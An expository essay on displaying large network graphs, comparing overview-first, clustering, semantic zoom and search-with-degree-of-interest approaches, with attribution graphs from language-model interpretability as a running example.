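# Interactive exploration and static presentation of large network visualizations

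## Large graphs and the ways to show them

A network, or graph, consists of items, called nodes, and the relations between them, called edges or links. In an airline's route map, the nodes are airports and the edges are flights. In a food web, the nodes are species and each edge joins a predator to its prey. Network visualization means drawing networks so that people can read them. The standard form is the node-link diagram, which shows each node as a point or box and each edge as a line.

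The main alternative to the node-link diagram is a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and a mark wherever two nodes are linked. Matrices work well for dense graphs. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on graphs of up to 100 nodes and 3,600 edges, in which matrices beat node-link diagrams on many tasks, but not on finding a path from one node to another. That task is hard in a matrix even when there are few edges. Node-link diagrams remain in use because people often want a graph to show how one thing leads to another.

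Lecture slides from Georgia Tech (2014) list computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's four tests for a readable network drawing: every node is visible, the reader can count the links at any node and follow any link from end to end, and clusters and outliers stand out. A careful drawing of twenty nodes can pass all four.

### Why a thousand nodes are too many

Screen space is the first limit on drawing a graph of a thousand nodes. A monitor of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million pixels, so each node gets a square about 45 pixels wide, enough for perhaps six letters of a label, before any edges are drawn. The edges then cross and cover one another until the drawing becomes what the field calls a hairball, in which a reader can make out the connections of a few nodes at the rim and little else.

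A larger screen would not solve this, because the reader's attention is also limited. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes whether people can perceive the elements of a drawing from whether they can reason about them. On reasoning, it refers to the psychologist George Miller's rule of thumb that working memory holds about seven items, plus or minus two. Someone looking for the shortest path between two nodes has to remember the best route so far while checking the next candidate, and each extra edge adds candidates.

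In a 2020 study, Yoghourdjian and colleagues showed 22 people with a background in computer science 42 node-link diagrams of 25 to 175 nodes, with two, four or six edges per node, and asked for the number of nodes on the shortest path between two highlighted ones. Participants could not highlight, drag or zoom. They were wrong or unsure more than half the time once the graph reached 100 nodes with two edges per node, 75 nodes with four, and 50 nodes with six. On the densest diagrams of 75 nodes or more, accuracy fell to about 17 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

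These thresholds come from one demanding task, one family of computer-generated graphs and one layout method, so they are not a general limit on node-link diagrams. Someone who only wants to know whether a graph has clusters can probably use a diagram of a much larger graph. But there are few other results to compare these thresholds with. Yoghourdjian and colleagues surveyed 152 experiments on node-link diagrams and found a median graph size of 49.5 nodes. Only 24 of the experiments used graphs with more than 500 nodes, and 20 of those tested tools that extract part of the graph for the participant to work on. Researchers have mostly assumed that large static pictures are unusable, and have seldom measured how well people can read them.

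### A graph from inside a language model

Research on artificial intelligence now produces graphs well beyond these sizes. One kind is the attribution graph, which maps the steps by which a language model arrived at a particular prediction. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next word or word fragment. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the current form of the method. Most nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. Other nodes stand for the words of the prompt (the text the model received), candidate next words, and whatever part of the computation the features fail to capture. An edge stands for the direct effect of one node on another, and its weight is the first node's activity multiplied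 by the strength of the connection. A later review of the method by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues gives the example of a small model that has to complete "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". In its graph, features for Texas feed features that promote the word "Austin", while other edges run directly from Dallas to Austin.

Such a graph covers only one prompt. It also describes a simplified stand-in for the model, so a reader's findings from it are hypotheses. Researchers test them by suppressing a feature in the model itself and observing the effect on the output.

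Even a short prompt can yield an attribution graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that after an automatic procedure removes the least influential parts, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. That is at least ten edges per node, compared with six in the diagrams where computer scientists resorted to guessing. Researchers also need to trace paths through the graph, such as the model's route from Dallas to Austin. The comparison is rough because the edges of an attribution graph carry weights and a program can hide the weak ones, but a plain picture of the whole graph is unlikely to be readable. By the time of the review by Lindsey and colleagues, users had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, a public website with a tool for browsing them.

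### From fixed figure to free browser

Ways of presenting a large graph differ in how much the author decides for the reader. In a fixed figure, the author chooses the nodes, arranges them and writes the labels. A figure with hover or filter keeps the author's arrangement but lets the reader point at a box to see what is in it, or hide a class of items. A free browser provides the graph and tools for moving through it, and the reader chooses where to go.

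Ameisen and colleagues publish the same graph in two of these forms. They gave a model the opening of an acronym for an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The simplified diagram of this computation has a handful of boxes, each standing for a group of similar features, and three main paths, which run from the words Digital, Analytics and Group to the output. Hovering over a box shows the features inside it. In the full browser, readers can click from node to node, select subsets and build their own groups. The diagram would lose little in print, but it contains the researchers' conclusions about which features belong together. The browser holds much more of the material behind those conclusions, but it shows far more than anyone can take in.

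"Interactive" can therefore refer to many kinds of control. In their survey, Yoghourdjian and colleagues sort the controls in past experiments into selecting items, exploring hidden parts, rearranging the layout, changing colours or shapes, changing the level of detail, filtering, highlighting connections and creating drawings. Of the 152 experiments, 80 had no controls, and no single kind dominated in the rest. A good result for highlighting a node's neighbours is not evidence that zooming helps.

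### Four families of interface

Any browser that shows only part of its content has to help users work on that part without losing track of the whole. Cockburn, Karlson and Bederson distinguish four ways to do this in *A Review of Overview+Detail, Zooming, and Focus+Context Interfaces*.

Overview-plus-detail shows the whole graph and an enlarged part of it in separate areas of the screen, as in an online map with a small inset that marks the region shown in the main window. A browser for the Dallas graph might keep a miniature of the graph in a corner and show the nodes around Texas at readable size. The inset takes up screen area, and the reader has to look back and forth and work out how the two pictures correspond.

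Zooming shows the whole graph first and then a part of it in the same area. Each view gets the full screen, but the reader must remember one while looking at the other. Many interfaces also use semantic zoom, which means they draw different things at each scale, such as group names at a distance and single nodes close up. Readers can zoom into a region without landmarks and lose all sense of direction, a common problem called desert fog.

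Focus-plus-context uses a single view to show the part of interest, enlarged or in full, inside its reduced surroundings. The familiar version is the fisheye, which magnifies the centre like a lens and squeezes the rest toward the edges, which makes distances and directions hard to judge. Another version leaves out nodes of low interest and distorts nothing. The difference matters when interpreting the evidence, because most experiments on focus-plus-context have tested distortion.

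Cue-based techniques change how items look without changing their size or position, or add markers for items off the screen. A search for "Texas" might colour every item with that word in its label and fade the others. To do this, the program needs information about each item beyond its position. Designers can add cues to any of the other three families of techniques.

Cockburn and colleagues conclude that "none of these approaches is ideal". Different approaches did best in different experiments they review, depending mainly on the task.

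### What a reader wants from a graph

*Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization* (Lee, Plaisant and colleagues, 2006) provides a standard list of such tasks. It collects questions that people ask about friendship networks, food webs and similar data, and breaks them into simple steps. Five broad tasks cover most of what a reader may do with a large graph.

Finding a node, such as the Texas feature, is the simplest task. Many other tasks start with it, but a search box makes it trivial, so Lee and colleagues suggest that experimenters may want to leave it out. Following a path means going from a node to its neighbours and on to theirs, often returning to an earlier node to try another branch. Grasping the overall structure means judging how large the graph is, whether it has clusters, and whether anything is separate from the rest. For this task, a quick estimate is sometimes more useful than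 an exact count.

To explain a mechanism, the reader has to go beyond what the drawing shows and decide which paths matter, what a group of nodes has in common, and how the parts together produce the result. Lee and colleagues place such work, including giving a group a meaningful name, among the high-level tasks that require interpretation. Discovering something unexpected is different because the reader has no question about it in advance. For example, a researcher might open the Dallas graph to confirm that the model goes through Texas and notice the edges that bypass it.

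Experimenters can score a shortest path as right or wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that spotting anomalies or clusters has no correct answer that can easily be compared with the participant's. Explanations are even harder to score. Research has therefore favored tasks that are easy to score. In the survey by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, 114 of the 152 studies set tasks about connections, and 66 of those had people find paths. On graphs of 1,000 nodes or more, the balance shifts toward overview tasks, which need no detailed understanding of the graph. This literature is likely to help least with explanation and discovery, the main reasons for opening a circuit graph.

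### Speed, comprehension and preference

Experimenters who compare two displays usually measure one or more of three outcomes. Speed is the time a person needs to finish a task. Comprehension is whether the person has understood the material. Studies of comprehension check at least whether answers are correct, and better ones also test whether the person can afterwards explain or apply what the display showed. Preference is which display people say they like. These outcomes are easy to confuse because a clearer picture might be expected to improve all three.

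The data offer little support for this. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, asked for the raw data of 386 experiments on user interfaces of all kinds and obtained usable sets from 73. Measures of accuracy and time correlated at .247, time and satisfaction at .196, and accuracy and satisfaction at .164. Squaring these correlations shows that one measure in each pair accounts for only about 6, 4 and 3 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlations are positive, so greater speed does not generally come with lower accuracy.

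An older analysis by Nielsen and Levy, which Hornbæk and Law discuss, looks more encouraging. Across 57 studies, users preferred the interface with which they performed best in about 75 per cent of cases. However, Nielsen and Levy worked only from published summaries and recorded which interface did better, but not by how much. Even at face value, their figure means that users preferred an interface with which they performed worse in about a quarter of cases.

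Speed can mislead because people also finish quickly when they give up. In the path-finding experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, errors on the densest diagrams rose with the number of nodes but response times did not, probably because participants saw that the task was beyond them and chose "unsure". Several of the physiological signs of mental effort rose with difficulty and then fell again on the hardest diagrams. Speed can also be misleading with ordinary text. In one experiment that Cockburn and colleagues review, a fisheye display led to the fastest reading but the poorest comprehension.

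Designers hold four main opinions on how to show a large graph. Some would show the whole graph first and let the reader narrow it down by zooming and filtering. Others would start with a search and let the reader expand outward from the result, so the whole graph never has to appear. A third group would enlarge whichever part interests the reader at the moment and keep its surroundings in the same view. A fourth would have an author who already understands the graph choose what the reader sees.

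## First view: show the whole graph, then let the reader narrow it

The best-known advice on displaying large collections of data is "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". Shneiderman (1996) called this the Visual Information Seeking Mantra in *The Eyes Have It*, where he reported rediscovering it in ten projects. For a network, it means showing the whole graph first, then letting the reader enlarge a region and remove whatever is irrelevant, and giving details about a node only when the reader asks for them.

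### The mantra and its seven tasks

The mantra includes four of the seven tasks that Shneiderman wants an interface to support. The table applies all seven to the Dallas graph, which shows a language model going from "Dallas" to "Austin" partly through the intermediate step "Texas".

| Task | What the reader does | Example in the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Takes in the entire collection | Sees all the features and where they connect most densely |
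| Zoom | Enlarges items of interest | Enlarges the area around the Texas features |
| Filter | Removes uninteresting items | Hides all edges below a chosen weight |
| Details-on-demand | Selects an item or group and gets its details | Clicks a feature to read what it responds to |
| Relate | Views relationships among items | Highlights everything that feeds "Austin" |
| History | Undoes, replays or refines earlier steps | Returns to the view before the last filter |
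| Extract | Saves a subset, or the settings that produced it | Exports the paths from Dallas to Austin |

Shneiderman combines these tasks with seven types of data: one-dimensional data such as text, two-dimensional data such as maps, three-dimensional objects, time lines, tables with many attributes, trees, and networks. He calls network drawing an "old but still imperfect art", because both the relationships and the users' tasks are complex. Network users also have tasks that the general list leaves out, such as finding the shortest or cheapest path between two items.

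Shneiderman says an overview-plus-detail display works for magnifications of 3 to 30 times, and anything larger needs intermediate views between the overview and the detail view. Readers filter with sliders and buttons, and the display should respond within a tenth of a second even when it holds tens of thousands of items. Readers get details once a few dozen items remain. Participants in Yoghourdjian and colleagues' study could still find paths in graphs of roughly that size, so a reader who follows Shneiderman's mantra needs only a rough impression of a thousand nodes before reading the few dozen that remain.

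Shneiderman calls the mantra only a starting point. He mentions that a foreigner who knows the name New Orleans but not its location may find the city more easily in an alphabetical list than on a map of the United States with 1,000 cities.

### Why start with the whole

Before criticising how people use the mantra, Craft and Cairns explain the reasoning behind it in *Beyond Guidelines* more fully than Shneiderman does. Some patterns are visible only in a view of the whole dataset. This view shows the data's major components, how they relate, and which features stand out. Seeing these early lets the reader discard irrelevant parts before spending time on them.

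An overview also shows how large the graph is. A reader who starts at a single node cannot tell whether the unseen part holds five nodes or five thousand, or when it is safe to stop looking. The overview remains useful later, too. Craft and Cairns point out that zooming in and zooming out serve different mental activities, although they look like mirror images on the screen. Zooming in reduces what the reader has to organise, while zooming out brings back surroundings the reader has seen but cannot recall, so that the reader can see where a newly found detail fits in the graph.

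The case for an overview is strongest when the aim is discovery. For example, searching for Texas in the Dallas graph would not find the edges that bypass Texas.

All of this depends on the overview showing clusters, gaps and odd connections, which a hairball does not show. To follow the mantra with large graphs, designers therefore need an overview that does not draw every node.

### Clusters that open

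On an ordinary monitor, a graph of 200,000 nodes leaves about ten pixels for each node, too few to draw a single letter. Elmqvist and Fekete's *Hierarchical Aggregation for Information Visualization* describes the usual solution, which is to draw groups of nodes instead of individual nodes.

A program first arranges the nodes in a tree of clusters. It can work from the bottom up, starting with each node as its own cluster and merging similar clusters until one remains. It can also work from the top down, starting with one cluster that holds every node and splitting it repeatedly. Both methods need a measure of similarity, such as the number of links between two groups or an attribute their members share. The program then draws each cluster as a single node, or metanode. The reader can open a metanode to see its members (drilling down) and close it again (rolling up).

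Programs also differ in when they compute the layout. Some lay out the entire graph and then group nodes that ended up close together, which is slow for very large graphs. Others build the tree of clusters first and compute positions only for the parts the reader opens. Elmqvist and Fekete consider the second approach more promising for large graphs, because it spreads the computation over the session and never requires laying out the whole graph.

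A metanode has to give some idea of its contents so that readers can decide which one to open first. It can show the number of members, their average, their range or their full distribution, but it should stay simple because a screen may hold many metanodes. It should also look different from an ordinary node, or readers will mistake a group for a single item. The University of New Hampshire's *Drill Down-Close Out with Hierarchical Aggregation* calls these cues "information scent", meaning visible signs of what lies behind an item.

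ASK-GraphView (Abello, van Ham and Krishnan, 2006) applies this approach to node-link diagrams of graphs with up to 200,000 nodes. According to Elmqvist and Fekete, the system clusters nodes hierarchically and draws each cluster as a metanode. When the reader opens a metanode, its contents appear while the neighbouring clusters stay closed, so different parts of the graph can be on screen at different levels of detail. Opening a metanode also brings more edges into view, so the system uses transparency and masking to keep them from hiding the nodes.

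### A thousand nodes, ten at a time

Suppose a program has sorted a graph's 1,000 nodes into ten clusters of 100, each containing ten clusters of ten. There are 111 clusters, including the one that holds the whole graph. If opening a cluster replaces it with its ten children, each opening adds only nine items to the screen.

| What the reader has opened | Clusters on screen | Single nodes on screen | Total |
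|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole graph | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One cluster of 100 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| One cluster of ten inside it | 18 | 10 | 28 |

A reader can reach any node in three openings, and the screen never shows more than 28 items. These numbers grow slowly with the size of the graph. A million nodes sorted the same way would take six openings and put 55 items on screen. The program should skip the view with a single item, because readers may think there is nothing more to see, as Elmqvist and Fekete warn about a similar display.

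Aggregation helps most when the reader inspects one region at a time. To compare three nodes from three different clusters of 100, the reader needs seven openings, and the screen then holds 64 items. A path across the graph can easily touch three clusters, so aggregation helps least when the reader is following paths.

### Semantic zoom

With semantic zoom, a program can draw something different when the reader zooms in on a metanode, instead of just enlarging it. According to *Semantic Zooming and Edge Bundling for Multi-Scale Supply Chain Flow Visualization* (2026), the idea goes back to Pad, an interface by Perlin and Fox, and its successor Pad++.

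In a clustered graph, semantic zoom lets the reader zoom in on a region and open its clusters with one gesture. Elmqvist and Fekete describe two rules for deciding how far to open them. Under one, the program opens clusters until no item on the screen is larger than a chosen size. The other is an entity budget, an upper limit on the number of items drawn at once. With a budget of 100, the example graph would first appear as 100 clusters of ten. If the reader zooms in until only one cluster of 100 is in view, the same budget is enough to draw all its nodes individually, so the screen stays about equally full.

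### What a closed cluster hides

The opening view loses more information about edges than about nodes. Suppose the example graph has 4,000 edges and the clustering is good, so that 3,200 of them run inside the ten large clusters. The opening view shows none of those. The other 800 run between clusters, and since ten clusters form only 45 pairs, the program merges them into at most 45 lines, with an average of about 18 edges per line. Unless line width or colour shows how many edges were merged, a line for one edge looks the same as a line for a hundred. If every pair of clusters has at least one edge between them, the overview shows every cluster connected to every other, and the reader learns almost nothing from it.

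Merged edges can also suggest routes that do not exist. If cluster A has a line to B and B has a line to C, a reader will infer a path from A to C. But the edge from A may end at one member of B and the edge to C may start at another, with no connection between the two. Designers can avoid this with path-preserving clusterings, which form the groups so that a route between clusters corresponds to a route in the graph.

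A bad clustering does more harm because it can hide what the reader is looking for. If a program sorts the features of the Dallas graph by topic and puts those for Dallas and Texas into one cluster called "places", the step from Dallas to Texas is hidden inside the cluster. The route through Texas and the direct route from Dallas merge into one line from "places" to "Austin". Every edge in the picture still corresponds to something real, but the reader can no longer tell whether the model reasons through the state or goes straight to the answer, and nothing on the screen warns them of this. Many clustering methods return clusters even when the graph has none, and a tidy tree of groups looks equally convincing in both cases.

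Summary values raise a similar problem. One of Elmqvist and Fekete's guidelines is "Beware that abstractions may lie", and they borrow an example from Andrienko and Andrienko, in which the Moon's average surface temperature may seem comfortable though actual temperatures range from −230°C to +130°C. Elsewhere in the paper, though, they say aggregates are guaranteed to be faithful to the levels below. They expect readers who drill down to uncover any inconsistency within a few levels. That will work if the reader opens the right cluster, but in a graph with 111 clusters, most stay closed unless something makes the reader suspicious.

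In a user study, Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud (2010), in *The Readability of Path-Preserving Clusterings of Graphs*, compared graphs with and without clusters shown as metanodes and found no significant difference overall. Clusters could help when the graph was highly connected. They also helped with questions about the whole graph if it was large and could be reduced to a few metanodes. Under those same conditions, people might do worse on questions about the attributes of particular nodes, as one would expect when clustering hides detail to show structure. These results give designers a reason to cluster dense graphs, but not to cluster every graph by default.

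De Luca, Hossain and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-level tree based approach for interactive graph visualization with semantic zoom*, propose drawing graphs without metanodes. They cite an earlier study by Wojton and colleagues as evidence that people have difficulty reading layouts made of clusters. They model their approach on online maps, which show a continent's largest cities and the main roads between them without merging cities into "metacities". Their program ranks the nodes by importance and draws a small tree that connects the top ones through real edges. Each further level of zoom adds less important nodes and keeps everything already shown.

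Such a drawing shows only real nodes and real paths, but it hides edges too. A tree that connects 1,000 nodes has 999 edges, so about three quarters of the 4,000 edges in the example would stay hidden until the program drew the full graph. The drawing also depends on a good ranking, just as metanodes depend on a good clustering. If the program ranks the Texas features low, the overview may leave them out.

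### A guideline that nobody had tested

*The Eyes Have It* reports experiments on filtering, but none that test whether people benefit from seeing the whole first, as the mantra recommends. In one experiment, 18 chemistry students queried a periodic table faster and with fewer errors using sliders than using a form. In another, 20 people did better combining search conditions graphically than textually. Shneiderman ends with a list of inventions, including fisheye views, that "will have to be tamed and validated".

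Craft and Cairns later reviewed the literature that cites the mantra and found no obvious study that had validated it. They counted at least 52 citing works, 34 of which presented new systems. The designers of those systems generally cited the mantra to justify their approach but rarely explained why they had chosen it, and many did not specify how they had applied it. One group of evaluators graded three hierarchy browsers by whether they supported Shneiderman's seven tasks, which the group said a visualization *should* support. Craft and Cairns object that a summary of one designer's experience had in effect become a rule. The mantra gives no guidance on which steps matter for which kind of data, or which to give up when a design cannot accommodate them all.

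A defender can reply that Shneiderman never offered the mantra as a rule. Craft and Cairns note that he described his ideas as "descriptive and explanatory", and they concede that "For most designers, the Mantra works." Advice that reminds beginners to include an overview and a filter can be useful even without a controlled trial. This defends Shneiderman, but it does not justify citing him as proof that an interface is sound. The evidence for the mantra is that people have built useful tools with it in mind. Nobody knows how those tools would compare with versions that opened on a search box, however often the mantra is cited.

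Visualization researchers still disagree about how far to rely on such advice. In *Navigating the Maze of Guidelines to Unify Visualization Design Recommendations*, Meyer, Quadri and Rosen report on a June 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, where 23 researchers discussed design guidelines in general. Angelos Chatzimparmpas argued against generalising, because a design that succeeds in a laboratory study with 100 students may fail with another audience or task, and added that a designer who follows the rules may only be following a script. Karen Schloss worried that some designers apply laboratory findings where they do not hold, and that others feel guilt or shame when they rightly ignore them.

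Michael Gleicher replied that guidelines are needed, right or wrong, because they help people make fewer bad visualizations. He thinks being easy to find, believe and use may matter even more for a guideline than being correct. The mantra does very well by that standard, which probably explains its success better than any evidence for it does. Michael Sedlmair thought the field spends too much time re-examining old guidelines that are already good enough, and also loses time by rejecting new work for breaking rules that are easy to check.

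Gleicher's argument is reasonable for advice that takes little effort to follow. An overview of a large graph takes a lot of work, because someone has to choose a clustering, and a poor choice can mislead. Schloss's own proposal, which fits this case better, is to start from the designer's goals and the viewer's tasks and ask which properties of a design support them. For the mantra, that means stating when an overview should come first. A reader who wants to know whether a graph has clusters, or what unexpected things it contains, has good reason to start with the whole graph. Shneiderman's foreigner doesn't, because they already have the name New Orleans.

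## Second view: start from a search and expand outward

Many people open a large graph with a name or topic already in mind. A fraud analyst may want to know what surrounds a suspicious bank account, or a programmer may want to know what depends on a piece of code before changing it. Van Ham and Perer (2009), in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, argue that an overview does little for such people because the clusters and outliers of the whole graph have no bearing on their question. Under their proposal, the user searches for a node, the program shows it with the most relevant part of its surroundings, and the user then expands the view in whichever direction looks promising.

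Van Ham and Perer's second argument is that working with the whole graph can be impractical. Some graphs are too large to send from a central server to every analyst's computer, and a phone may lack the power to lay them out. Privacy rules may also keep designers from seeing all the data, so they can't compute an overview in advance. Their own system doesn't solve the privacy problem, since its server loads the whole graph into memory and scores every node before anyone searches.

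A picture that starts from one node can still become large. In van Ham and Perer's example, a collection of US court cases, 2,345 cases lie within two citations of a single employment ruling, so the program needs a rule for choosing which ones to show.

### The degree-of-interest function

The usual rule is a degree-of-interest function, which scores each node by combining its general importance with its nearness to what the user is looking at. Furnas (1986), in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, based it on how people describe large structures from memory. He asked people in Texas and New Jersey which ten US states a newly arrived child should know about. Both groups named major states such as New York and California, but Texans also listed Arkansas, and New Jerseyans listed Connecticut. A state made the list if it was important or close to home. Furnas expressed this trade-off as a subtraction:

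DOI(x | y) = importance(x) − distance(x, y)

Here y is the focus, the node the user is looking at, and x is any node. For a tree, Furnas measures distance as the number of edges between the two nodes. He sets importance to minus the depth, so the root scores 0 and each level scores one less than the level above it.

In an example tree of 40 nodes, the root has three children, each child has three of its own, and each of those has three more. The focus is one of the 27 bottom nodes, at depth 3.

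| Node | Importance | Distance from focus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The focus | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Its parent | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Its grandparent | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| The root | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| A sibling of the focus | −3 | 2 | −5 |
| A sibling of the parent | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| A sibling of the grandparent | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| A cousin of the focus | −3 | 4 | −7 |

Each step up from the focus adds a point for importance and subtracts a point for distance, so every node on the way to the root has the same score. If the program shows only nodes that score −3 or more, the user sees only the path from the focus to the root. Lowering the threshold to −5 adds the siblings of the nodes on that path, for a total of ten nodes. At −7 the view has 22 nodes, and at −9 it has all 40. The function only selects what to draw, even though Furnas's title includes the word "fisheye". Jakobsen and Hornbæk treat this selection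 as separate from how to present what is selected.

Furnas tested the idea on 20 people, using a botanical classification that none of them knew. They saw two excerpts and had to say which came first in the full text. With two ordinary 22-line excerpts, they were right 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. With one ordinary excerpt and one chosen by degree of interest, they were right 64 per cent of the time, and with two chosen that way, 75 per cent. Furnas attributes the gain to the structural information in the selected views. The experiment measured whether people knew where they were in an indented list, so it is weak evidence about following paths in a network.

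### From trees to graphs

A general graph has no root from which to measure importance. Van Ham and Perer therefore take importance from the number of links at a node or from one of its attributes. They also add a term for the user's search, on the grounds that the words someone typed are evidence of what they care about. Their full function is:

DOI(x | y, z) = API_diff(x) + UI_diff(x, z) + D(x, y)

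API, or a priori interest, is Furnas's importance. UI, or user interest, measures how well node x matches the search terms z. D depends on the distance from the focus. The paper's formula adds D where Furnas's subtracts it, so D must be a score that falls as distance grows. Designers can also give each edge a weight, so that the distance between two nodes depends on which edges connect them as well as how many.

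The subscript "diff" stands for diffusion. In Furnas's trees, no node scores higher than its parent, so the nodes above any threshold always form one connected piece. In a graph, an important node can sit behind several unimportant ones. A threshold could then return scattered fragments, and a program working outward from the focus would stop at the first unimportant node. To avoid this, Van Ham and Perer give each node the greater of its own importance and a fixed fraction of its highest-scoring neighbour's score. Suppose the fraction is one half and every edge has a cost of 1. A node of importance 8 raises a neighbour of importance 1 to 4, and that neighbour raises the next node to 2. The program can follow these rising scores to the important node. An edge with a higher cost passes on less, and search scores spread through the graph in the same way.

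The program then builds a connected subgraph of a chosen size. It starts with the focus and lists the focus's neighbours as candidates. It adds the candidate with the highest score, puts that node's neighbours on the list, and repeats until the subgraph reaches the chosen size. This method is greedy (it takes the best option at each step and never reconsiders), so it may miss the best subgraph, but checking every possible subgraph would take too long.

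To expand the picture, the user clicks a node, and the program adds a fixed number of its highest-scoring hidden neighbours. Another click adds the next batch. Adding neighbours in batches keeps nodes with hundreds of links from cluttering the screen all at once. The program also highlights a few directions, ideally fewer than five, where it estimates the most interesting hidden nodes are.

### Searching 300,000 court cases

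Van Ham and Perer tried this on more than 300,000 US federal court cases joined by 3.3 million citations. They scored a case as important if it came from the Supreme Court or many other cases cited it. In one scenario, an analyst searches for "religion AND discrimination" and picks a 1980 case, Miller v. Texas State Board of Barber Examiners. The resulting graph includes McDonnell Douglas v. Green, an early Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination. Neither a keyword search nor a list of the Miller case's citations would have found that ruling, because it does not contain the search words and has no direct citation link to Miller.

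In another scenario, the analyst wants cases about biological evolution and picks a recent search result. The graph shows a cluster of rulings on evolution and creationism seven steps away from the chosen case. The analyst reads the case and finds that it concerns the "evolution of common law". The case's surroundings in the graph reveal that it was a false match.

The evaluation consists of four such scenarios. Van Ham and Perer call them "anecdotal evidence" and say that neither of them is a legal expert. They also report weaknesses. Procedural rulings cited by thousands of cases keep appearing even when they are of little legal interest, and edges are still hard to follow where the subgraph is dense. A user who wants to check one particular citation may not find it, because the program adds cases in order of interest.

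There is better evidence that people will use such a tool. Perer later worked on SaNDVis, a browser for finding colleagues in a large company. The user enters a topic and gets a graph of the 25 best-matching people, drawn from records of almost 450,000 (Perer, Guy and colleagues, 2011, *Unearthing People from the SaND*). Perer and Guy (2012) report in *SaNDVis* that over 1,800 people used the browser during more than 12 months of deployment. In a smaller study of another tool, 12 people experienced in data analysis generally rated its exploration aids favourably, one of which was a search for related nodes (*Graph Exploration with Embedding-Guided Layouts*, 2022). Neither result shows whether people found better answers than they would have with an overview.

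### A slider and a search on the same graph

A search reduces a graph to what is relevant to one node. The sliders that Shneiderman recommends for filtering also reduce the graph, but they apply the same minimum value everywhere. Pruning an attribution graph works the same way as a slider, with influence on the model's output as the value.

Filtering with a slider and starting from a search can return entirely different edges. For example, an invented route map has seven airports, including Kirkwall, Westray and Papa Westray in the Orkney Islands north of Scotland. One user sets a slider to show routes with at least ten flights a day. Another searches for Westray and asks for four airports.

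| Route | Flights per day | Slider at 10 | Search for Westray |
|---|---|---|---|
| London–Paris | 20 | Shown | Hidden |
| London–New York | 18 | Shown | Hidden |
| London–Edinburgh | 15 | Shown | Hidden |
| Paris–New York | 12 | Shown | Hidden |
| Edinburgh–Kirkwall | 3 | Hidden | Shown |
| Kirkwall–Westray | 2 | Hidden | Shown |
| Kirkwall–Papa Westray | 2 | Hidden | Shown |
| Westray–Papa Westray | 1 | Hidden | Shown |

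The search scores each airport using Furnas's subtraction, importance minus distance. Importance is the number of routes at the airport, and distance is the number of flights needed to reach it from Westray. Westray and Kirkwall score 2, Papa Westray scores 1 and Edinburgh scores 0. London also scores 0, but the program can reach it only through Edinburgh, and by then it has already selected four airports. Each user sees four airports and four routes, but they share only one airport, Edinburgh, and no routes.

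To see the flight between Westray and Papa Westray, the first user has to lower the slider to 1, which brings back the entire map. On a graph of thousands of nodes, the entire map is a hairball. The second user cannot tell from the picture that London is a hub. Combining the two methods takes care, because setting the slider to 10 before searching for Westray removes it, so the search finds nothing.

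### Knowing what to search for

A search only helps a user who knows what to search for. A researcher who does not suspect that a language model uses Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin has no reason to type "Texas". Van Ham and Perer acknowledge that earlier work on degree of interest largely ignored how to choose a starting node. They suggest keyword search, search by category, or a simple chart of all the nodes that the user can pick from. The chart would help a user without a search term, but it is also an overview, though without edges.

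Other designers have the program make suggestions. *Orion* (2016) does this for users who are building a query piece by piece. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Pienta, Lin and colleagues, 2015), a program that detects outliers can suggest the first node. The user can then start without a search term, but has to trust the program's criteria for what is unusual.

### What the screen leaves out

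A user who has expanded outward from one node may also not know what is missing. Abello, Hadlak and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks* that this is harder to work out in a graph than in a tree, because the parts missing from a pruned tree are always at the bottom, while those missing from a graph can be anywhere. Users also cannot tell why a node scored highly once the program has added several kinds of interest into one number, so Abello and colleagues let users inspect and change each component of the score.

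Van Ham and Perer's program draws faded edges from visible nodes toward hidden ones and prints each node's total number of neighbours beside it. Pienta and colleagues add charts that summarise the attributes of a node's hidden neighbours, so the user can see what kind of nodes they are before opening any.

Ghani, Henry Riche and Elmqvist (2011), in *Dynamic Insets for Context-Aware Graph Navigation*, show some of the missing nodes themselves. When an edge runs off the screen, their program places a small window near the point where it leaves. The window shows the node at the other end and its surroundings, and clicking the window takes the user there. A degree-of-interest function determines which nodes get a window. *Two-point Equidistant Projection and Degree-of-interest Filtering for Smooth Exploration of Geo-referenced Networks* (2024) uses a similar selection for small maps of cities,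 with adjustable weights for factors such as distance and population.

Ghani and colleagues compared their insets with Bring & Go, a technique that temporarily pulls a node's neighbours close to it so that the user can pick one and travel to it. Twelve people used both on graphs of 101 nodes, in which a central node had 20 neighbours and each neighbour had four more. Bring & Go was 15 per cent faster for counting which neighbours belonged to a category. Insets were 89 per cent faster for finding the neighbour inside a small red circle, and 44 per cent faster when the circle was too big to fit in the inset. Accuracy did not differ significantly, and all 12 people preferred the insets. The large gains are unsurprising because they came on tasks about a neighbour's surroundings, which insets display and Bring & Go does not.

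In a follow-up, six people used insets on a network of 450 authors and about 1,000 edges. They completed their tasks accurately but rated the technique's efficiency at only 2.8 out of 5 and its visual clutter at 4. Up to 25 insets appeared along the edge of the screen, and several participants asked for filters. Each inset shows an off-screen part of the same drawing, so the program must already have laid out the whole graph. Insets therefore don't suit van Ham and Perer's method, which leaves most nodes without a position.

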